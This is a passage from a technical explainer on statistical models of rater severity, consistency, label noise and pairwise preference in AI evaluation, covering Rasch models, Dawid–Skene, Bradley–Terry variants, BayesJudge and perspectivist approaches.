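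The confusion may come from raters who use several middle scores. Someone who mostly gives 3s, 4s and 5s on a seven-point scale can have thresholds that are close together between those scores, but the thresholds for giving a 1 or a 7 will be far from the middle, so the overall spread of the thresholds is still large.

Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, describe a model that measures centrality with a single number per rater, ω, which multiplies the common thresholds:

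ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − dₘ − sⱼ − ωⱼτₖ

The central rater in the example has an ω of 2. A rater with an ω below 1 favours the ends of the scale. Jin and Eckes simulated 25 raters with known values of ω and checked which statistics could recover them. The standard deviation of each rater's thresholds correlated with true centrality at .83 to .98, and the correlation was lowest when raters had only 80 scores each.

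The standard deviation of a rater's scores, which requires no model, did almost as well, with correlations of .84 to .96 in the opposite direction. However, the simulated raters all received performances of similar quality. In a study where one rater sees only mediocre outputs, a narrow range of scores may be accurate.

Estimating separate thresholds for each rater also requires more data. A common rule of thumb is at least ten ratings in each category, so a seven-point scale requires at least 70 ratings from each rater, and more if some scores are rare.

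### Fit statistics as a check on consistency

A rater may have ordinary severity and thresholds and still score erratically. To detect this, researchers compare each score x with the score e that the model predicts on average:

z = (x − e) / √w

Here w is the model's predicted variance for the score. In the worked example, the harsh rater has an expected score of 3.00 and a variance of 0.50. A 5 from this rater gives z = 2 / 0.71 = 2.8, and analysts usually treat values beyond 2 as surprising.

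Two statistics summarise these surprises for each rater. *Outfit* is the average of z², so a few wild scores can raise it a lot. *Infit* gives each z² a weight of w, which makes it less sensitive to isolated outliers:

infit = Σwz² / Σw

Infit and outfit both equal about 1 if the rater's scores vary as much as the model predicts. An infit of 1.3 means roughly 30% more variation than predicted. Many analysts accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, or from 0.7 to 1.3 when the stakes are high.

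In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted the model to five raters' safety judgements of 100 conversations from the DICES dataset. The raters applied different standards. Their severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, and pairs of raters gave identical answers only 28% to 63% of the time. But each rater applied their own standard about as consistently as the model predicted, with infit values between 0.89 and 1.16. "Severity" can mislead here because higher scores meant more harm, so the most "severe" rater was the one who saw the least harm.

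A model can fit well even when individual scores are imprecise. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. The values of z had a standard deviation of 1.015, almost exactly what the model predicts, but the typical prediction error was 0.89 points on a five-point scale. The model fitted well because it had correctly estimated how noisy the ratings were. For the same reason, infit mainly compares raters with each other. If all raters became equally careless, the model would predict more noise for everyone, and each rater's infit could stay close to 1.

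Low fit values are harder to interpret. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for Facets, says that centrality usually makes raters too predictable and pushes their fit values noticeably below 1. In simulations by Jin and Eckes, this held when the criteria were similarly difficult. When the criteria differed a lot in difficulty, the pattern reversed, and the most central rater had an average infit of 1.45. A rater who gives a middling score on both an easy criterion and a hard one is too low on the first and too high on the second, which looks like inconsistency. Researchers who want to detect centrality should therefore look at the thresholds.

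Low values can also mean that raters consulted each other. The model treats every rater as an independent expert, in the words of Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*. If two raters agree on their scores in advance, the model counts one judgement twice, and its estimates look more precise than they are.

### Drift and other changes in severity

To measure drift, researchers divide the ratings into periods and add two terms:

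ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − dₘ − sⱼ − gₜ − bⱼₜ − τₖ

The term gₜ is a change that affects all raters in period t, and bⱼₜ is rater j's own departure from it. A model with only gₜ would miss a single rater who grew harsher while the others stayed the same. In the third week, a rater with a severity of 0.2 and a bⱼₜ of 0.8 scores as if their severity were 1.0. Researchers can distinguish drift from a change in the outputs only if some outputs appear in several periods or the outputs are rated in random order.

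Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, models a rater's severity in each period as dependent on their severity in the period before. This suits gradual change. For a sudden change, such as after retraining, Linacre suggests treating the person as two raters, one before and one after.

Such terms can also test whether a rater is equally severe on every criterion. In the German exam, 10 of the 54 rater-criterion combinations differed from the model's predictions by at least two standard errors, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. A single severity estimate per rater was therefore too simple, even for trained examiners. A similar term can capture a rater's preference for one AI system, but estimating it requires several scores from that rater for each system.

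### Why raters need outputs in common

The model can separate severity from quality only if there is linkage, or overlap, between raters. Suppose that raters 1 and 2 score only system A's outputs and give them an average of 4. Raters 3 and 4 score only system B's outputs and give them an average of 3. At least two explanations fit these scores equally well:

| | Quality of A | Severity of raters 1 and 2 | Quality of B | Severity of raters 3 and 4 | Predicted averages |
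|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 3 and 4 are harsh | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 and 3 |
| System B is worse | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 and 3 |

Adding any number c to both the quality of B's outputs and the severity of raters 3 and 4 has no observable effect, because (θ + c) − (s + c) = θ − s. The difference between the systems is therefore not identifiable, and collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't help. Comparing raw averages doesn't avoid the problem. *Judging Plans and Facets*, a set of notes on the program, points out that using raw scores means assuming all judges are equally severe. Here, that assumption amounts to choosing the second explanation without evidence.

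If raters 2 and 3 score some of the same outputs, the difference between their scores on those outputs shows how much harsher one is than the other. Raters 1 and 4 can then be compared even if they share no outputs, because rater 1 shares outputs with rater 2, and rater 4 with rater 3.

A link between two raters based on few shared outputs can be very imprecise. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two raters' scores on one shared output has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the difference in severity in the example. Averaging over 25 shared outputs reduces this error to 0.2. Errors build up along a chain of links, so the error across four such links is 0.4.

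The German exam shows how fragile the links between raters can be. One of the 18 raters gave an additional mark to two essays from each of the other 17 raters' workloads. Without this person, the pool would have split into three groups with no essays in common. The smallest group had two raters, so only about four essays linked it to the others, and misjudging those essays would have shifted both raters' estimated severity. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* (Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) recommends adding sets of responses specifically to connect raters. Anchor outputs, whose quality is already well measured, can serve the same purpose.

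Having several raters score each output isn't enough to link all the raters. Raters 1 and 2 could both score all of system A's outputs and have no outputs in common with the other raters. Linkage matters when raters see different systems or when researchers want to compare individual outputs. With the balanced designs in the previous section, researchers can compare systems without any shared outputs.

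### Linear mixed models and models of consistency

Many researchers outside education would use a linear mixed model, which keeps the basic equation and adds an overall mean μ:

xᵢⱼ = μ + θᵢ − sⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as μ, with quantities modelled as random draws. In the simplest version, qualities, severities and noise come from normal distributions, whose variances are the variance components in the previous section. Treating raters as draws from a population also leads to shrinkage, which helps when a rater has few scores.

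Linear mixed models are easy to fit and give results in points on the original scale, but they work less well near the ends of that scale. In the worked example, a linear model that estimated a severity gap of one point from middling outputs would apply the same gap to excellent ones, where the Rasch model predicts only half a point. This matters for AI evaluation because raters often give good systems mostly top scores. A broader family of mixed models can combine the two approaches by predicting logits instead of scores. The Council of Europe guide notes that the many-facet Rasch model is a special case of that family.

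Both models, in their basic form, assume that all raters are equally consistent. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, drop this assumption and estimate severity, consistency and restricted use of the scale together. A simple way to add consistency is to multiply the whole right-hand side by a number aⱼ:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = aⱼ(θᵢ − dₘ − sⱼ − τⱼₖ)

Suppose two outputs differ in quality by 1 logit. For a rater with aⱼ = 2, the better output's logits are 2 higher at every step, so the rater usually scores it higher. For a rater with aⱼ = 0.5, they are only 0.5 higher, and the two outputs' scores overlap heavily. The model weights each score by aⱼ when it estimates an output's quality, so the first rater's scores count four times as much as the second's. This is sensible if the second rater is careless. But the model estimates aⱼ from how well a rater's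 scores follow the estimated quality, which is based on everyone's scores. An expert who notices errors that the others miss could therefore get a low aⱼ and lose influence.

| Model | How raters can differ | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixed model | Severity | Equal steps between scores; equally noisy raters; normal distributions |
| Basic many-facet Rasch model | Severity | Equally consistent raters; the same thresholds for everyone |
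| Rasch model with ω or separate thresholds | Severity and centrality | Equally consistent raters |
| Generalised model | Severity, consistency and use of the scale | Usually a normal distribution of quality; steady severity and consistency |

All four models assume that raters judge independently and that a single quality underlies the scores, although each has extensions that relax some of its assumptions. According to the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), even generalised models typically assume that a rater is equally severe towards everyone and that the order of the ratings doesn't matter.

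### Whether the data should fit the model

Most statisticians would try several of these models and keep the one that describes the data best. Followers of Rasch object to this and instead choose the model first, then require the data to fit it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that in this tradition poor fit is information about the raters, the questions or the concept, and adjusting the model would hide it.

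Their reason is a property called invariance. In the basic model, the logits for two outputs differ by θ₁ − θ₂ whoever the rater is, so the comparison doesn't depend on who made it. A harsher rater is also harsher on every output. Neither is true once raters have different values of aⱼ, and which rater is harsher can then depend on the output. Suppose two raters both have a severity of 0 and the threshold is 0, but aⱼ is 2 for the first rater and 0.5 for the second. For an output of quality 1, their logits are 2 and 0.5, so the second rater is harsher. For an output of quality −1, they are −2 and −0.5, so the first rater is harsher.

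In the dataset that Sachdeva and Boudol used, more than 11,000 people had rated the hatefulness of social media comments by answering ten questions, most of which offered five options. The estimated thresholds for the question about genocide were in the wrong order. When a higher threshold falls below a lower one, the option between them is not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness, which suggests that raters couldn't use it as intended. The dataset's developers reduced the question to two options. In the final scale for human raters, eight of the ten questions had fewer options than the raters had seen. Merging options made the scale more orderly but discarded distinctions that raters had tried to make.

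Uto and Ueno, by contrast, argue that severity, consistency and range restriction all matter for model fit and accurate measurement, especially when raters are diverse. If some raters are less consistent than others, a model that ignores this gives their scores too much weight.

Deciding whether data fit a model well enough also takes some judgement. Niu and colleagues concluded from the leftover patterns in their data that six questions about AI safety didn't measure a single quality. But the largest pattern accounted for 27% of the leftover variance, equivalent to about 1.6 questions, and anything below 2 is acceptable by the rule of thumb they cite.

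The Rasch position makes most sense when researchers can act on what they find. An exam board can rewrite a question or retrain a rater before the next session. A team with a finished set of crowd ratings can often only discard data or accept a more flexible model. Discarding data is especially risky when the subject is contested, because a rater who fits the model badly may be careless or may have a coherent view of harm that the other raters don't share.

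## The case for estimating rater bias: models for labels and pairwise choices

The many-facet Rasch model requires scores that run from low to high. Raters often instead give labels with no natural order, such as "mistranslation" or "grammar mistake", or pick the better of two outputs. They still differ in how often they err and in which direction. Statisticians have separate models for labels and for choices, but these also estimate the raters and the outputs together from the same ratings.

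### The Dawid–Skene model

The usual way to combine labels is a majority vote, which gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for patient records, which contain errors although nobody has the patient's "true" response to check them against. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each label, for each true label. A lenient safety rater might have this one:

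| True label | Rater says "safe" | Rater says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95% | 5% |
| Unsafe | 40% | 60% |

This rater misses many unsafe outputs but seldom raises a false alarm. An "unsafe" label is 12 times as likely when the output is unsafe as when it is safe (60% against 5%), while a "safe" label is only 2.4 times as likely when the output is safe as when it is unsafe (95% against 40%). The rater's "unsafe" labels therefore deserve more weight than their "safe" labels, a difference that a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

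If the matrices are known, we can combine the labels with Bayes' rule. The probability that a given label is the true one is proportional to its prior probability (how common the label is) multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the label they gave if that label were true.

Suppose that safe and unsafe outputs are equally common. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says "safe". Two others, who are right 60% of the time, say "unsafe":

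- if the output is safe: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072
- if the output is unsafe: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The output is safe with probability 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8, although the majority called it unsafe. At least six of the weaker raters would have to agree to outweigh the better one. The result also depends on the prior, and the same three labels would give a probability of 0.5 if only one output in five were safe.

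### Estimating labels and matrices together

In practice, researchers know neither the true labels nor the matrices. Dawid and Skene estimated both with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between them:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix, and how common each label is, as if the guesses were correct.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each true label.
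4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, the guesses are probabilities, so step 2 counts outputs in fractions. Suppose a rater labelled three outputs whose current probabilities of being safe are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and called only the first and third safe. The rater's estimated chance of calling a safe output safe is (0.9 + 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.6.

Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as a "slow but sure way" to the estimates. However, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a 2024 survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, points out that it can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the initial guess matters.

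The raters' confusion matrices cannot always be identified from their labels. With two labels and two raters, the table of joint answers contains three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of safe outputs. Adding a third rater gives seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. According to the survey, three raters who label enough of the same outputs are sufficient under mild conditions, such as each rater's answers depending at least partly on the truth.

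*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) showed that overlap between pairs of raters can be enough, which requires fewer shared outputs. This works if, for each label, some rater almost never gives it wrongly. One well-trained rater who shares outputs with everyone else would meet this condition. Since researchers don't know in advance who that is, the paper suggests giving every pair of raters some outputs in common. Psychometricians give the same advice about linkage for scores.

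More data cannot resolve one ambiguity in the model. If we swap the true labels "safe" and "unsafe" for every output, and swap the rows of each rater's confusion matrix, the model fits the data equally well, but the good raters now appear to be nearly always wrong. Researchers exclude this solution by assuming that raters are right more often than not.

The survey compares the model with majority voting on three datasets that crowd workers had labelled and for which the correct labels were known:

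| Dataset | Items | Raters | Errors, majority vote | Errors, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% |

The model made fewer errors on all three, though by only ten items on Bluebird. Modelling raters doesn't guarantee an improvement. One method in the same comparison, which gives each rater a single accuracy figure, got 49% of the RTE labels wrong, far worse than voting. It was designed for data in which every rater labels every item, but crowd workers rarely label them all.

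Full confusion matrices need a lot of data. Each rater has two unknown error rates with two labels and 90 with ten. Researchers with few ratings can instead estimate a single accuracy figure per rater, or share matrices among similar raters.

### When raters make the same mistakes

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters err independently given the true label. Under this assumption, if an output is unsafe, learning that one rater missed the problem shouldn't change our estimate of whether the next one will. The assumption often fails because raters who had the same training may miss the same problems, and most people without medical knowledge will miss a subtly wrong drug dose.

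Suppose five raters, each right 70% of the time, say "unsafe", and a sixth, who is right 90% of the time, says "safe". If all six err independently, the odds in favour of "unsafe" are (0.7/0.3)⁵ × (0.1/0.9), or about 7.7 to 1, a probability of 88%. But if the five always agree with each other, they provide only one rater's worth of evidence, even though each is still right 70% of the time. The odds are then (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.26 to 1, and the probability of "unsafe" falls to 21%.

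The EM algorithm can make the problem worse. Because the five raters outvote the sixth, the algorithm treats many of their shared errors as correct labels. It then raises its estimate of their accuracy and lowers its estimate of the better rater's.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty about the wrong label, even though each judge's error rates are known exactly. The paper is about AI judges, but the mathematics applies equally to people.

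They also prove that adding judges doesn't always help. In one of their cases, every judge says "yes" half the time whatever the true label is, so a single vote gives no information about the label. But the judges vote alike under one label and not under the other. With enough votes, a researcher who measured how strongly the judges agree could identify the label almost perfectly, while one who assumed the judges vote independently would learn nothing. In another case, each judge is better than chance, but sometimes they all choose the wrong answer together, and the standard analysis counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence for that answer.

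The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues describes a partial remedy, which is to sort raters with correlated answers into groups, combine the labels within each group, and treat each group as a single rater. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, this gave more accurate labels than ignoring the groups. The method can't help with an error that all raters share, because no group would disagree.

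### Pairwise choices and the Bradley–Terry model

When raters choose between two outputs, the simplest summary is each system's win rate, but a system can achieve a high win rate by facing weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, allows for this by giving each system a positive number λ for its strength:

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

A system of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Writing R for the natural logarithm of λ gives an equivalent form that depends only on the gap between two ratings:

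P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same question, uses a version of this model for its rankings. The Elo system, familiar from chess, uses the same formula but adjusts the ratings after every vote. Its final ratings therefore depend on the order of the votes, unlike ratings fitted to all the votes at once.

Severity cancels in pairwise choices, but raters still differ in how well they can tell a better system from a worse one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each rater k a discrimination parameter θₖ for this ability, much like the consistency parameter aⱼ in the generalised Rasch model:

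P(rater k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−θₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

If system i is better than system j by one rating point, raters choose it with these probabilities:

| Discrimination θ | Chance of choosing the better system |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 27% |

A rater with θ = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative θ tends to prefer the worse system.

The formula contains only the product of θₖ and the rating gap, so reversing the sign of every rating and every θ changes nothing, because (−θₖ) × (−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)) = θₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ). In the reversed solution, the worst system ranks first and every good rater appears to favour worse systems, yet it fits the votes equally well, however many are collected. Liu and colleagues therefore require the θ values to add up to 1, which rules out the reversed solution because its values would add up to −1.

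Liu and colleagues justify the constraint by assuming that most raters are responsible, much as users of the Dawid–Skene model assume that raters are mostly right. But the constraint applies to the total, not the number of raters, so a few very consistent raters with unusual tastes could outweigh a larger number of noisy ones. When they fitted the model from five random starting points without the constraint, two runs gave one ranking and three gave its reverse. The rankings were stable with the constraint.

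### How am-ELO performed

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. They dropped everyone with fewer than 50 votes because that was too few to estimate θ. This left 42 raters and 4,321 votes on 20 systems, or 13% of the data. People who vote 50 times or more may judge differently from ordinary visitors.

The paper measures how well each method predicted votes using the AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a higher predicted probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. Random guessing scores 0.5. Traditional Elo scored 0.7492, fitting all the votes at once scored 0.7503, and adding the rater parameters raised the score to 0.7581. The gain over Elo is about 0.009, only slightly more than the ±0.007 margin reported for each figure.

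The rankings changed little. The two new methods ranked the chatbot Vicuna-7B above Koala-13B, while Elo ranked Koala higher because it overweighted Koala's many wins over weak opponents. Fitting all the votes at once was enough to reverse their order, so the change can't be attributed to modelling the raters.

The benefit was larger in simulations, where the researchers corrupted the votes of up to half of the raters. Some of these raters reversed every verdict, some called everything a tie, some replaced every win with a tie or a win for the other side, and some mixed these behaviours. Calling everything a tie hardly affected any method's ranking. In the other cases, am-ELO's ranking disagreed with the original ranking only about 30% as much as the other methods' rankings did. am-ELO also identified the corrupted raters with an F1 score of 90% to 95% (F1 penalises both misses and false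 alarms).

These simulated raters were easy to detect because even the "random" ones never reported the original winner, while a real person who clicks without reading will pick it about half the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that θ mainly captures discrimination and consistency with other raters, but they suggest that platforms warn or exclude raters with low values and reward those with high ones. As with aⱼ, this could penalise an expert who notices what most raters miss.

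Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, describe unreliable raters differently. In their model, a rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(rater prefers i to j) = q × λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ) + (1 − q) × ½

The two models make different predictions for easy comparisons. A rater with θ = 0.5 picks the better system 62% of the time when the gap is one point and 88% when it is four. A rater who sometimes tosses a coin and also reaches 62% at one point (q = 0.53) reaches only 76% at four, because inattention causes errors on easy comparisons too. Real raters may show both patterns. In the first section's repeat test with ChatGPT users, slight preferences changed more often than strong ones, but about a quarter of the strong ones changed too.

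Because q can't be negative, the reversed solution doesn't arise, but the model can only ignore a rater who reliably picks the worse system. Aczel and colleagues report that their rankings are more robust than the standard model's. The paper discloses that two of the three worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of rater evaluation.

### Why forced choices hide ties

None of these models allows for a rater who thinks two outputs are equally good. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes ties in a model that combines human raters with AI judges. Each pair of outputs has a preference θ, which is positive if A is better (and is unrelated to the θ in am-ELO), and a tie tendency τ. The probabilities of the verdicts "A", "tie" and "B" are proportional to e^θ, e^τ and e^−θ. If θ = 1 and τ = 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

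Each human rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix for these verdicts. The model assumes that a rater first forms a verdict with the probabilities above and then reports it, possibly with errors. Two raters who make no reporting errors can therefore disagree about an ambiguous pair, which isn't possible in the Dawid–Skene model.

Zhang and colleagues prove that researchers can't estimate how often raters see a tie if raters must choose a side. Let q be the share of forced choices that go to A, and let u be any share of ties. Now set the true probabilities to:

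- tie: u
- A: (1 − u) × q
- B: (1 − u) × (1 − q)

Among people with a preference, A's share is (1 − u)q / (1 − u), which equals q for any u. If 60% of forced choices go to A, 60% of people may prefer A and 40% B, or half may see no difference, with 30% preferring A and 20% preferring B.

This version of the proof assumes that people who see a tie drop out of the data. If they toss a coin instead, the observed share for A is its true share plus half of the ties. A 60% result could then come from 60% preferring A and 40% preferring B, or from 20% preferring A, nobody preferring B and 80% seeing a tie. A developer who sees only forced choices can't distinguish users who are divided from users who mostly have no preference.

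In a simulation with coin tosses, the estimated probability of a tie was still about 0.1 too low after 1,000 pairs, but it was close to correct when raters could answer "tie".

### Separating preference from position

Position preference causes a similar problem. If a judge always sees output A first and usually picks it, A may be better or the judge may favour whatever comes first. Zhang and colleagues give each AI judge an order term β, which is positive if the judge favours the first position. It adds to the preference for A when A comes first and subtracts from it when A comes second. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then:

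A shown first: ℓ₁ = 2θ + 2β

A shown second: ℓ₂ = 2θ − 2β

Adding the equations removes β, and subtracting them removes θ:

θ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 4 and β = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 4

Suppose a judge picks A nine times as often as B when A comes first, and picks A and B equally often when A comes second. Then ℓ₁ = ln 9 = 2.2 and ℓ₂ = 0, so θ and β are both 0.55. Without the position preference, the log-odds would be 2θ = 1.1, so A would win 75% of decided comparisons. Averaging A's win rates in the two orders (90% and 50%) gives 70%, which understates A's advantage.

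With only the first order, we would know that θ + β = 1.1 but not the value of either term. Ties don't affect the calculation, because τ cancels when we compare A with B. Since judges usually give verdicts rather than probabilities, researchers have to estimate β from many pairs.

On a set of news summaries, all three AI judges in the study favoured the second position, but to very different degrees. The estimates of β were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 908 of 1,000 pairs, and on 794 of those it chose the second summary both times. A common precaution is to keep only the pairs where the verdict stays the same after a swap, which would have discarded about nine-tenths of Claude Haiku's pairs.

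BayesJudge has no order term for human raters, although the same algebra would apply to them. Asking people about each pair twice doubles the cost, and they may remember the pair the second time. A cheaper method is to randomise the order, record it, and estimate each person's position preference from how often they choose the left-hand output across many pairs. Sports statisticians extend the Bradley–Terry model in the same way to allow for home advantage.

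### How BayesJudge performed

Zhang and colleagues first simulated 1,000 pairs with two human raters, an expert and a novice, and two AI judges. The estimated confusion matrices were very close to the true ones. The square root of the summed squared errors in the nine entries was 0.065 for the expert and 0.054 for the novice, or about 0.02 per entry. When they added a rater who always answered "A", the model detected this pattern, and its estimates for the expert and for the pairs were almost as accurate as before.

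The simulation favoured the method in one respect. To save computation, the program attributes all of a pair's labels to the pair's most likely verdict, and the simulated raters also all responded to that verdict. The full model lets raters form different verdicts about the same pair, but the simulation didn't test how well the shortcut works when they do.

Position preference was harder to estimate. The estimate was 0.01 for the unbiased AI judge, whose true value was 0, and 1.40 for the biased judge, whose true value was 2.0. Correcting the biased judge's choices with that estimate would leave almost a third of the bias.

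The researchers also tested the model on new judgements with parts of it switched off. The average probability that the model gave to the actual judgements fell by about 40% without the order term, but by less than 3% without the human confusion matrices. Most of the benefit in this simulation therefore came from correcting the AI judges.

For a test on real ratings, the researchers used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowd workers scored news summaries by 16 systems. They converted each rater's scores for two summaries into a preference or a tie, so severity cancelled, and added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini in both orders. They then hid one person's answers at a time and predicted them from everyone else's:

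| Method | Correct predictions, experts | Correct predictions, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| BayesJudge, human ratings only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| BayesJudge, AI judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| BayesJudge, both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the AI judge made the experts much easier to predict and the crowd workers much harder. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the confusion matrices. When they predicted from human ratings alone but used the matrices estimated with the AI judge, the figures were 67.0% for the experts and 43.3% for the crowd workers. Without the AI judge, the five crowd workers outnumber the experts and largely determine the model's estimate of the right verdict. Adding the judge moves that estimate towards the experts' verdicts.

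This shows only that GPT-4o-mini agreed more with the experts, not that the experts were right. A different AI judge might have shifted the verdicts differently. The drop for crowd workers also suggests that the independence assumption fails here, because crowd workers agree with each other in ways that the model's verdicts don't explain.

Crowd workers tied on 13.9% of pairs and experts on 15.9%, so the raw data don't support the paper's further interpretation of the crowd workers' matrices as a habit of calling a tie when in doubt. Raters also didn't choose ties themselves, because the ties came from equal average scores.

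On SummEval, the model's uncertainty about a pair was moderately correlated (0.40) with how much the eight raters disagreed. This uncertainty could help researchers decide which pairs need more raters, but some of the correlation arises because the model had used the same people's ratings. In a second test, on 303 chatbot comparisons with two human ratings each, BayesJudge correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out answers, compared with 67.2% for the best alternative. The difference is about five of the 122 answers in the test set, which contained a fifth of the pairs.

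To test how many raters the method needs, the researchers repeated the SummEval analysis with smaller panels. With one expert and one crowd worker, the two confusion matrices looked almost the same. With one expert and three crowd workers, a common pattern emerged among the crowd workers, but the expert's matrix was still unclear. The two groups were clearly distinct only with two experts and four crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model needs at least two raters of each type, but they never tried two of each. They also judged the separation by looking at plots of the matrices, and each person in these panels had judged hundreds of pairs, far more than most raters in AI evaluation do.

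## The case for keeping differences between raters

The models in the previous two sections mostly assume that each output has one latent quality or one true label, and that raters who depart from it are making errors. Many researchers who study offensive language and other contested subjects reject this assumption. They think several answers to a question such as "Is this joke offensive?" can be valid, so "correcting" a rater may erase a legitimate opinion. This view is called perspectivism.

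### Why there may be no single true score

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) argues that raters can label the same item differently without any of them being wrong, for example because the item fits several categories. It distinguishes weak perspectivists, who collect many labels for each item but combine them into one, from strong perspectivists, who keep all the labels when they train and test AI systems. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) counts the Dawid–Skene model as weak perspectivism, because the model weights raters differently but still estimates a single label for each item. People who correct ratings therefore disagree mainly with the strong version.

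Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, think that some of the confusion comes from the word "bias", which means a systematic distance from the true value in statistics but prejudice in everyday use. If researchers define the truth as the average rating, anyone far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. But that person may belong to the group that a comment insults and understand a slur that the other raters missed, in which case the average may reflect prejudice.

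Only some disagreement between raters is worth keeping. Fleisig and colleagues note that raters may disagree because the instructions were vague, which better instructions could fix, or because people who fully understand the question hold different opinions. Sirotkina warns that combining labels on a contested question favours whichever group dominates the panel, while keeping every label on a factual question can make noise look like a point of view.

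Basile and colleagues extend their argument to medicine, where experts often disagree too. They cite a kappa of only .25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. Medicine is a weaker case for strong perspectivism, since low agreement may just mean that the question is hard. A chatbot's statement about a drug dose, for example, can be wrong even if half the raters accept it.

### What perspectivists report instead

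*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) identifies three main approaches, which model the distribution of labels, groups of raters or individual raters.

In the first approach, the target is the share of people who choose each label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. If only the majority label counts as correct, the second and third labels are equally wrong. Li and colleagues add up the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares. Putting all the probability on the second label gives an error of 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.86, and putting it all on the third gives 1.26. A prediction of 50%, 30% and 20% gives an error of 0.02.

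The same measure shows how well a panel captures the distribution. If h is the share of people who choose each label, m randomly chosen raters have an expected error of:

(1 − Σh²) / m

In the example this is 0.54/m, or 0.054 for ten raters.

A distribution of ratings mixes opinions with accidental errors. If everyone thinks a reply is safe but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the result looks like a 10% minority who think it unsafe. Researchers need repeated ratings from the same people to tell errors from opinions.

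A distribution also doesn't show who holds which view, so some researchers report results by group. Sirotkina collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 American adults and trained a model to predict which groups would view an image more favourably. For photographs of protests from an earlier study, the model predicted that Republicans and conservatives would view the images with higher violence scores more favourably, a difference that a single average would hide.

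The third approach is to predict each person's rating. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, trained a model on the text and the rater's identity and demographics. The model had the smallest average error for every demographic group on a large dataset of toxic comments, but did worse than a fine-tuned language model on the safety ratings in DICES.

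Someone who has to choose between two systems still needs a way to combine these results. Fleisig and colleagues observe that perspectivist papers mostly test their models against majority labels, partly because the field lacks good alternatives.

### Harshness and differences by topic

Suppose raters score equal numbers of political and medical answers, and the panel's average is 5 for both topics. Rater 1 scores everything a point lower than the panel. Rater 2 scores political answers a point lower and medical answers a point higher.

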